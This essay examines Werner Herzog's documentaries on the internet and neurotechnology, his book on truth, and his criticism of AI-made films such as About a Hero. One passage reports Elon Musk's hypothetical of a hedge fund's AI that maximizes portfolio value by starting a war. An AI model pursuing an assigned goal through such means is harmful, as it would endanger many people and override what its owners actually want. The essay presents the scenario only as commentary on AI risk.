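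McNiel gives a longer account in Mitnick Security's *An Unexpected Journey With Werner Herzog*. He recalls that Herzog refused a second time, saying the internet wasn't interesting enough. Then a severed cable cut off large parts of Arizona, and McNiel sent Herzog a news report about tearful students who could not hand in their homework. Herzog called to ask what the fuss was about, since losing the internet would only take everyone back to the 1980s, when he had been getting by fine. McNiel replied that it would take them back to the 1880s, and Herzog agreed to make the films.

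After a shoot at a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, Herzog wrote to McNiel that the project had become a feature and that he would like to submit it for an Academy Award. He added that only *Grizzly Man* had ever outgrown his plans like this. Motherboard instead traces the change to his visit to the houseboat of Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext" and had designed an alternative to the web in which the links between pages are much easier to see. In the film, Herzog tells Nelson that he seems to be the only person around who is "clinically sane", and Nelson, delighted, takes Herzog's picture.

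### Lo and Behold, from UCLA to the solar flare

*Lo and Behold* has ten short chapters. It begins in a corridor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), that Herzog calls "repulsive". The corridor leads to a room where the computer scientist Leonard Kleinrock thumps a refrigerator-sized machine to show how tough it is. In October 1969, researchers used the machine to connect a UCLA computer with one at the Stanford Research Institute. They tried to type "login", but the system crashed after two letters, so the first message on what became the internet was "lo". Herzog plays the opening of Wagner's *Rheingold* over the scene and treats the room as a shrine.

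Herzog said in UCLA Samueli's *Werner Herzog film follows internet from its birth at UCLA* (2016) that nobody had seen the internet coming, including the people who started it. Kleinrock corrects him in the same article, citing a July 1969 press release in which Kleinrock predicted computer networks that would serve homes as the electricity and telephone companies did. He admits that he missed the social side and did not expect his granddaughter and his 99-year-old mother to be online at the same time one day.

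The second chapter celebrates what the network can do, such as letting thousands of amateurs contribute to medical research by playing an online game. The third, "The Dark Side", consists of a single scene about the family of Nikki Catsouras, who died in a car crash. A first responder photographed her mutilated body and sent the pictures to friends. The pictures spread across the internet, and strangers used them to taunt her family. Her mother says on camera that she has always believed the internet is a manifestation of the Antichrist.

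When Time asked Herzog whether he sympathised, he said that in her case it was probably the only answer, but the internet has no human qualities. "It's the humans who are evil", he said, and asked whether anyone would call electricity good or evil. He is right that people are to blame, but the internet, unlike electricity, can store a photograph and provide copies to anyone who asks. Without that, the cruelty of a few strangers could not have followed the family for so long.

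Herzog then turns to people who live without the internet. Some are recovering addicts at a treatment centre near Seattle. Others believe that phones and wireless networks make them ill, and have moved to Green Bank, West Virginia, where the authorities restrict radio signals to protect a large telescope. Hyperallergic's *Werner Herzog Taps into the Humanity of the Internet* admires Herzog's kindness to them, and describes them as "people made physically ill by cell phone and wifi signals". Their symptoms are real, but controlled experiments have not shown that the signals cause them.

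The fifth chapter is about how the internet might end. The astronomer Lucianne Walkowicz explains that a large enough solar flare could bring down the network within days. In the 1850s, an eruption on the sun knocked out telegraph lines. People could manage without the telegraph, but according to Shepherd Express, the film warns that a similar flare today would take out the power grid and might kill millions. Herzog went further on PBS and spoke of billions of dead, because we cannot go back to hunting and foraging. His prediction assumes that nobody would restore power before the food ran out.

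The hackers in the sixth chapter are more cheerful. Kevin Mitnick describes how he got into Motorola's systems by talking to a few trusting employees on the phone. Herzog is pleased that Mitnick did it for sport and never sold what he took.

### Musk, the robots and the dream

Elon Musk wants people to settle on Mars while they still have the technology to get there, in case they lose it in a disaster on Earth. When he remarks that we cannot yet get even one person to Mars, Herzog offers to go, one way. Musk says this sounds great, looks at the floor, then explains that he would rather sell return tickets, since more people would go if they knew they could come back. Kim's *Here's Elon Musk's Reaction to Werner Herzog's Mars Ticket Request* quotes the exchange in full. Herzog told Time that he made the offer to get Musk to smile and liven up.

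Herzog thinks colonizing Mars is a bad idea. He told the journalist Hayley Tsukayama that colonizing the ocean floor would be a thousand times easier and that we had better look after our own planet, although he would still go to Mars if he could take a camera. In the film he lets Walkowicz make the objection, then cuts to Musk, who sits in silence for a long time before saying that he remembers only his nightmares. The audience doesn't hear the question Musk was answering, which was about his dreams. Herzog says he waited 20 seconds for the reply. Because of the cut, Musk seems to be brooding over Walkowicz's criticism.

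Musk is less afraid of an AI with a will of its own than of one that pursues the goal its owners gave it. His example is a hedge fund that tells its AI to maximize the value of its portfolio. The best way to do that might be to bet against consumer companies, buy shares in arms manufacturers and start a war, even though nobody in the example wants one.

The robots at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh are much less threatening. They look like small dustbins on wheels and play football, and they are supposed to beat the human world champions one day. Herzog asks Joydeep Biswas, a student who works on them, whether he loves the team's star, Robot 8. "Yes, we do", Biswas says. Another roboticist says it will be great when robots have anything like the intelligence of a cockroach.

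That remark is now out of date. In 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2 model let a robot follow instructions in ordinary language, including some about objects it had not encountered in training. By late 2026, general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid. They still failed often, but they could attempt a task described to them, which a cockroach cannot do.

Sebastian Thrun, an AI researcher at Stanford, points out that after a car accident only the driver learns from the mistake, whereas a self-driving car can pass the lesson on to every other self-driving car. Thrun also expects robots to make films, though perhaps not as good as Herzog's. "Of course not", Herzog replies, according to Brooklyn Magazine's *Werner Herzog Has Logged On*. At the Sundance festival, he said that computers could not match his films even in 4,500 years, according to No Film School's *Herzog Tells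 NFS* (2016).

The last chapters are about how these technologies will affect people. The cosmologist Lawrence Krauss wonders whether our distant descendants will need human company at all. He says that sounds awful, but adds that maybe it will be fine. Herzog then cites the Prussian general Clausewitz as saying that war sometimes dreams of itself, and asks his interviewees whether the internet dreams of itself. The quotation may be invented, like the one he attributed to Pascal in *Lessons of Darkness*.

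Most of the interviewees don't know how to answer when Herzog asks whether the internet dreams of itself. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain gives the best answer. He says that Tim Berners-Lee could think up the World Wide Web, build it on top of the internet and choose not to patent it, so "the web is the internet dreaming of itself". Zittrain takes a question about machine consciousness and answers it by describing people's freedom to build something that the network's designers had not planned. Herzog told UCLA that nobody can really answer the question, because we cannot define dreams or consciousness, and that asking a deep question is sometimes more important than getting an answer. The question is still odd coming from him, because he insists that the internet has only technical qualities.

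The film ends back in Green Bank, with people playing bluegrass together. Herzog told Tsukayama that he was not promoting their way of life, and that it would hardly work in New York, with 2,000 fireplaces in Central Park.

### Whether the sponsorship shows

*Lo and Behold* does not advertise NetScout's products, and Herzog had final cut. According to Motherboard, the company asked him only to remove some of the most abhorrent comments by internet trolls, and he agreed. In *Does The Internet Dream About Itself?*, a page from Saville Productions, one of the film's producers, he says he was "completely left alone".

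McNiel remembers it differently. He told Redding and Hunt, in *The Two Werner Herzogs*, that he came up with the ten chapters and the list of interviewees, although Herzog did his own research and suggested names. He also said that he had to keep Herzog from making the film too dark. Redding and Hunt conclude that the film is a commercial, but they overstate their case. They say that the agency proposed a feature from the start, whereas McNiel's article says that it proposed shorts, and they cannot show that NetScout cut anything except the trolls. Still, by McNiel's account, Herzog was not left completely alone, because the sponsor's side drew up the chapters and the list of interviewees.

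The agency was open about its aims when it entered the film for advertising awards. D&AD's *Lo and Behold Reveries of the Connected World* carries the agency's statement that the film shows how "our lives are absolutely dependent on constant connectivity". In its entry for Love the Work (2017), the agency explained that friends and colleagues would ask the people who make companies' security decisions about the film. A frightening film suits this purpose better than a flattering one. Arnold recalls Herzog saying over dinner that a solar flare would send us back to the 1880s, and McNiel says he used that line to recruit him.

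The sponsorship shows mainly in which dangers the film covers. It spends plenty of time on hackers and a general collapse but little on surveillance, and NetScout was an early developer of packet sniffers, tools that record the data passing through a network. There is no evidence that the company asked Herzog to avoid the subject, and he may simply have been more interested in other threats, such as solar flares.

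### Theater of Thought

Yuste, who runs a neurotechnology centre at Columbia University, wanted a film about the benefits and risks of neurotechnology. In *The Need to Protect the Data in Our Brains*, Hond (2022) quotes him defining it as "methods or devices or tools to record or change brain activity". Herzog said in TheWrap's *Werner Herzog’s Fascination With ‘What Goes on in Our Minds’* (2022) that he agreed to make the film within five minutes and did not want to wait for financing. In 2021 Herzog and Yuste, his scientific adviser, spent two weeks driving to laboratories and companies across the United States.

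One of their first stops is Kernel, a company that makes a brain-scanning helmet. Its founder, Bryan Johnson, wants to make the helmet light enough to wear all day and cheap enough for everyone. The helmet's optical sensors measure the concentration of blood in different parts of the brain, which rises with activity. Yuste puts the helmet on and tells what he calls an outrageous lie, that five plus five is eleven.

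Sloan Science & Film's *Werner Herzog Scans the Brain* reports that the scan changed at the moment of the lie, but Hyperallergic's *Werner Herzog’s Anticlimatic Exploration of the Human Brain* found that nothing lit up in a meaningful way. Even if the scan did change, the demonstration would prove very little, because Yuste was also speaking, concentrating and probably enjoying himself, and any of these could alter the blood flow. To show that the helmet had detected a lie, Yuste would at least have had to state many true and false sums in random order and have somebody pick out the false ones from the scans alone.

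The film has much better evidence for brain–computer interfaces, devices that turn brain signals into commands for a machine or send signals into the brain. The most powerful ones need electrodes in or on the brain, because sensors outside the skull cannot pick out particular neurons. Eberhard Fetz showed in 1969 that a monkey with an implant could learn to move the needle of an electrical meter with its brain activity. John Donoghue's work extended this to artificial limbs, and the film includes a clip of a paralysed woman steering a robotic arm to bring a bottle to her mouth and drinking through a straw. The surgeon Edward Chang places 128 electrodes on the brain of a man who cannot speak after a stroke, and a computer turns the signals into sentences on a screen.

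Herzog loves the woman's smile. In *MIND-ALTERING*, a Sloan Science & Film interview from the film's 2024 cinema release, he imagines a prison that gives its inmates implants and forces them to shoot each other. He dismisses this as too far-fetched and wants to celebrate the advantages.

Yuste is more worried. He chairs the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for laws to protect the privacy and integrity of a person's mind and brain data. Supporters of these laws point out that some devices can already extract words or intentions from brain signals. If companies sell such devices to healthy people, they will collect recordings that may reveal more as decoding improves, so users cannot know what they are giving away. A device that sends signals into the brain could also change what a person feels or does. Supporters therefore want the laws passed before the products become widespread.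 Shea (2022) notes in *Professor Rafael Yuste and Werner Herzog's New Film Collaboration Premieres* that the film ends at the presidential palace in Chile, which had recently amended its constitution to protect brain data.

Hyperallergic objects that nobody knows whether technology will ever turn thoughts into readable data. The case of Chang's patient only partly answers this objection, because he has electrodes on his brain and wants the computer to understand him. Reading an unwilling person's mind with a helmet would be very different. But lawmakers need not wait for perfect mind-reading, because a recording that reveals only an illness or a strong emotion is already private.

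The film could have challenged this argument more. The Neurorights Foundation's *Theater of Thought* says that the foundation "teamed up" with Herzog, and it lists the foundation's treasurer, its general counsel and Yuste among the interviewees.

### Odd questions and missing follow-ups

Herzog's admirers think his ignorance of technology helps him. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Werner Herzog's internet doc is one of his best* (2016) praises his incisive questions. *Herzog's Cartesian Theater* (Zuk, 2025) compares him with Socrates, who claimed to know nothing and questioned people who thought they knew.

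Herzog asks Kristin Lauter, a mathematician who led research for Facebook's AI effort, whether encryption could protect data from the brain. She says that a device like the helmet could encrypt the data before sending it. Then he asks, as a child might, whether we can be absolutely sure that nobody will ever break the encryption. Her answer, which a company would be unlikely to advertise, is that this might be guaranteed for up to 50 years, but not for ever. Someone who wore the helmet at 20 could therefore live to see the recordings decrypted.

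But encryption does not protect people from a company that holds the key, and in Sloan Science & Film's account the discussion stops at code-breaking. Herzog might have asked the Facebook researcher in front of him what Facebook would do with the data. A. O. Scott of *The New York Times* had made the same complaint about *Lo and Behold*. In the extract in Afflictor's *Does The Internet Dream Of Itself?*, he says that the film "barely explored" connectivity as a tool of corporate and state power. He also notes that Thrun praises the online courses of his company, Udacity, without mentioning their widely reported failure to live up to their promise. Herzog could have asked about that failure without any technical knowledge.

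Film Comment's *Film of the Week* argues that Herzog is not a very good interviewer, and its best example is a scene with the security analyst Shaun Carpenter. Herzog asks whether we could be in the middle of a cyberwar without noticing, Carpenter says "Sure", and Herzog doesn't follow up. The critic is right about this scene, because almost anything could be happening without our noticing, and the answer is worthless until somebody asks who is attacking whom and how Carpenter knows. He is also right that the story of one family, the Catsourases, is too little for a chapter on online abuse, although a wider survey would probably have left less room for them.

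Herzog sometimes lets a claim pass because he likes it. In *Theater of Thought*, the neuroscientist Jack Gallant says that the human brain never really contains any truth, only shades and nuances that reflect a person's history. Herzog doesn't ask how Gallant could know this if his own brain contains no truth. Zuk thinks that the film quietly resists the idea, but Herzog told Sloan Science & Film that he found it partly alarming and partly reassuring, because it encouraged him to look for poetry and be inventive. The idea also suits his belief in ecstatic truth.

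## What Herzog says about AI, and who disagrees

Herzog returned to ecstatic truth in a short book, *The Future of Truth*, published in German in 2024 and in Michael Hofmann's English translation in September 2025. By then anyone with a computer could make a convincing picture of something that had never happened, and interviewers wanted to know what Herzog, the best-known defender of invention in documentary, thought of that.

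### The Future of Truth

Herzog calls truth "an incessant striving" rather than "some kind of polestar in the sky" that people will one day reach. He says this journey into a twilit forest gives life its meaning. Tertulia Moderna's *Book Review* (2026) quotes the passage and describes the book as examining what it means to seek truth among misinformation and deepfakes, which are AI-made pictures or recordings of real people.

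Many of his examples come from art, and he reuses the *Pietà* and the false Pascal quotation. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Werner Herzog's truth*, he also spends nearly four pages on the preposterous plot of Verdi's *La forza del destino* and concludes that audiences still accept the story and its emotions as true. The opera is a better example than the telephone book, because it shows that a story nobody believes can still move people. But it does not help with deepfakes, because a fake video of a politician works only if people believe it shows something that really happened.

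Engelsberg Ideas calls Herzog's *The Future of Truth* "astounding", while Publishers Weekly calls it a "scattershot rumination". World Literature Today criticizes Herzog for never defining ecstatic truth. Defector's reviewer had been fascinated by the idea for years and hoped the book would flesh it out. He found that it "doesn't quite manage this" and that the chapters flit from one concern to the next like blog posts.

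The missing definition matters more now than in 1999, because readers could have used it to tell Herzog's inventions from deepfakes. As the Washington Examiner observes, he has turned his scepticism on facts just when AI and fake news have made many people want to defend them. *Werner Herzog Is Ready for the Post-Truth World*, in The New Republic, describes him as "somewhat at peace" with the demise of the conventional notion of truth.

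### AI's fabrications and his own

He is much less accepting of films made by AI, mainly because he thinks they are bad. On Conan O'Brien's podcast in September 2025, he said he had seen short films made entirely by AI, including the story and the acting, and that they looked "completely dead". The A.V. Club's *Werner Herzog gazed upon the "empty and soulless" abyss of AI-generated movies* also gives his explanation that such films contain only the lowest common denominator of what fills the internet. On Freakonomics Radio, he called a film with an AI script and AI images "a stillborn baby" and "only mimicry of invention".

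His explanation is roughly right when people use AI carelessly. A generative model learns from existing examples which words or images tend to go together, so a user who asks for a scene and specifies little else will probably get a typical one. When Herzog says "soulless", he is judging the films, not offering a theory of machine minds. In 2016 he had told UCLA that we cannot even define consciousness.

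Herzog told O'Brien that AI has "glorious, magnificent abilities" in science, pharmaceuticals and transportation, and he doesn't mind students using new tools as long as they understand the concepts. But he expects AI to become "the overwhelming face of warfare", and he compared it to a nemesis because of all the "cheating, pretending, propagandizing".

Herzog is in an awkward position to accuse AI of pretending, because he wrote a sentence himself and attributed it to Pascal. One possible defence is that his inventions draw on experience. The New Republic's reviewer takes him to believe that suffering and loss become true only when somebody sees or lives through them. Herzog knew Dieter Dengler when he invented the ritual with the doors, and the ritual expresses a fear that Dengler had, whereas an AI model has never met anybody. This helps to explain why the doors work so well on screen.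 But the Pascal sentence did not depend on knowing anyone, and a director who knew Dengler equally well could have used AI to make the scene.

Herzog also cannot claim to be more honest than everyone who works with AI. He admits to his inventions in interviews, but a filmmaker who uses AI can disclose it to the whole audience in a notice at the start of the film.

Scale is the most defensible difference between Herzog's inventions and AI fakes. Herzog invents a few things per film and puts his name to them, so a journalist who wonders about one can ask him, as Ebert did about the jellyfish. AI fakes cost very little to make, and their makers can stay anonymous. Piotr Winiewicz, who directed a film with an AI imitation of Herzog, told Variety in November 2024 that checking a single picture takes ages and a lot of resources, while "people in small bedrooms" can have a terrifying impact. This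 is a good reason to fear mass fabrication, but not an argument against signed works of art made with AI. Herzog's only argument against those is his judgement that the ones he has seen are dead.

### The interviews of September 2026

A year later, Herzog accepted a role for AI in filmmaking, though mainly as an insult to other directors. He was speaking to Ryan Lattanzio of *IndieWire* while in Venice with *Bucking Fastard*. The A.V. Club's *Werner Herzog invites AI "filmmakers" to fail* quotes him as saying that some work is so standardized that AI can step in, "because there's not real storytelling". He said he would welcome AI to replace "all the idiots who are into nothing but repeating".

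Herzog concedes less here than he seems to, because he still thinks that AI can only imitate and adds only that some filmmakers do no better. The joke is also hard on the crews of such films, who did not choose the formula and would lose their jobs along with the filmmakers he mocks.

At a press conference in San Sebastián on 18 September, Herzog told young people not to live "a life dictated by algorithms" and to be very careful with AI too, according to ABC Color's *Herzog pide a los jóvenes evitar "una vida dictada por algoritmos"* (2026). *Herzog*, in the Basque newspaper *Berria*, reported that he spoke in favour of guarding one's attention (Ugarte Irizar, 2026). Six days later, the Berlin newspaper *taz* published an interview with much the same appeal in its headline, not to hand your thinking over to some algorithm. The interview, *Regisseur Werner Herzog im Interview* (Abeltshauser,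 2026), also quotes him as saying that the world opens itself to those who go on foot, which sounds like his alternative.

Herzog presumably means the algorithms that pick the next video or post for a user. Concern about them is older than concern about generative AI, and separate from it, since a person could avoid every AI-made film and still spend the evening scrolling through a feed. Herzog has followed his own advice, and still had no mobile phone in 2016.

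### About a Hero

Herzog's harshest words to *IndieWire* were about Winiewicz's film *About a Hero*, which opened the IDFA documentary festival in Amsterdam in November 2024. The film begins with Herzog's boast that a computer will not make a film as good as his in 4,500 years. An AI imitation of Herzog then investigates the mysterious death of a factory worker in a small town. The cast includes the actress Vicky Krieps. Between the scenes, artists, philosophers and scientists talk about AI.

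Winiewicz described the making of the film to anlen and Cizek in *The Synthesis*, a column on AI and documentary. He started in 2018, when few suitable tools existed, so his team built its own text generator and fed it Herzog's voice-overs, books and interviews. They called it Kaspar, which is also the name of the foundling in Herzog's 1974 film. Kaspar could not write a screenplay, so the team had it generate a passage, used the last sentence as the prompt for the next, and repeated this until they had characters, places and something like an investigation. Then they edited the text heavily. Winiewicz took an early line about "a hero dreaming up surprisingly ordinary dreams" as a sign that the model had learned Herzog's patterns.

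Kaspar shares the writing credit with two people. Voices of VR's *“About a Hero” Doc Written by AI Trained on Werner Herzog Corpus* says that Winiewicz and his producer, Mads Damsbo, set themselves rules to make the film a true collaboration between man and machine. But when anlen and Cizek asked whether AI was a tool or an author, Winiewicz answered "A tool" and said he was no advocate for AI.

He says he never meant to challenge Herzog. He told Variety that he made the film to express scepticism about AI, and that he wanted "to see what happens when someone is trying to hijack your likeness". Herzog's remark about 4,500 years interested him as an example of how people feel superior to machines. He is more scrupulous than Herzog about not misleading viewers. He wanted nobody to feel cheated, so the opening scene discloses what the film is and includes some of the discussions with lawyers.

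*Variety*'s review called the film "blithely incoherent", according to The A.V. Club. The method may be partly to blame, because if each passage grows out of one sentence in the passage before it, only the editing connects the end of the story to its beginning.

Herzog called the idea "phenomenally, abysmally stupid" and the result "a failure, period". But in *Werner Herzog Demolishes Talentless Hacks Who Use AI to Imitate Other Filmmakers*, Landymore (2026) quotes him as acknowledging that Winiewicz, the young director, never intended to remake any of Herzog's films, only to make something "in the spirit".

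Winiewicz and Herzog give different impressions of whether Herzog agreed to this. Winiewicz called him "an involuntary actor in this film, with his permission, of course", and JoBlo has repeated that Herzog gave permission. Herzog told *IndieWire* that Winiewicz wanted him to explain things and have his voice in the film, and that he immediately refused. But he also said he respected free speech, and told Winiewicz to "go ahead and fail".

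Both accounts can be true. Herzog refused to take part but did not try to stop the film, and a hopeful director could easily hear "go ahead" as permission. In May 2024 Herzog and Winiewicz had dinner, watched the film and discussed it at length. Winiewicz left confident that Herzog would not sue him. He also recalled that Herzog saw more of James Joyce in the film than of himself, "which was not a compliment". Winiewicz assured Variety that Herzog had approved of the film, but this is harder to accept unless approval just means that Herzog raised no legal objection.

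It is also unclear whether "go ahead and fail" covers training a text generator on someone's books. When anlen and Cizek spoke to Winiewicz, more than 25,000 artists and cultural workers had signed a petition against the unlicensed use of creative works to train AI. Winiewicz said he would sign any petition now, but wondered whether such training might also be "a democratization of the process".

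In 2022, the programmer Giacomo Miceli launched *The Infinite Conversation*, a website that plays an endless AI-generated discussion between Herzog and the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek. Miceli wanted to show how easy it had become to fake a voice. The two men suit the project because both have famous accents and a reputation for saying strange things, so listeners will overlook sentences that mean very little.

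### Whether AI can make something new

Herzog calls what AI does mimicry and thinks it can only recombine what people have already made. Most people who like working with AI disagree and think it can produce something new.

Paul Schrader, the director who wrote *Taxi Driver*, is one of them. In January 2025 he wrote on Facebook that he had asked ChatGPT for film ideas to suit himself and other famous directors, and that every idea was good and original. He asked why writers should spend months searching for one. But he had requested ideas in established styles, which is close to what Herzog means by mimicry, and he alone judged the results. The idea is also often the easy part of making a film, and the one for *Fitzcarraldo* fits into one sentence.

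Alexander Kluge, who signed the Oberhausen manifesto and helped found New German Cinema, made images with AI in his last years. DLD News' *When AI Becomes “Smarter than Its Developers”*, which draws on one of his final interviews, presents him as exploring AI's ability to reveal hidden truths in unexpected ways. This idea is close to Herzog's ecstatic truth. A picture can show somebody something true even if the AI model that made it does not understand it, and Herzog said in Milan that the viewer completes the truth in his own soul. If so, it is not obvious why a person must have invented the picture.

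Herzog has also done a fair amount of recombining. His *Nosferatu* is a remake, and the sentence he invented and attributed to Pascal works because it sounds like something Pascal might have written. Winiewicz used Kaspar to imitate Herzog in much the same way, but he told the audience it was an imitation.

In mathematics, AI has already made something new. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released by OpenAI that month. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no efficient way to do it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. A system that learns from existing work can therefore go beyond it, and Herzog is wrong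 if he means that AI can only repeat.

It doesn't follow that AI can make a good film. A computer can check a proof step by step, so an AI system can try a great many arguments and keep one that works. The nearest substitutes for such a check in film are ratings and ticket sales. A system trained to maximize those would probably make more of what people already like, which is the standardized cinema that Herzog wants to hand over to AI.

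*About a Hero* is weak evidence either way, because Winiewicz's team began with the technology of 2018 and today's models are far more capable. Herzog made his 4,500-year prediction in 2016. No AI film seems to have impressed him yet, but ten years later the figure already looks much too high.
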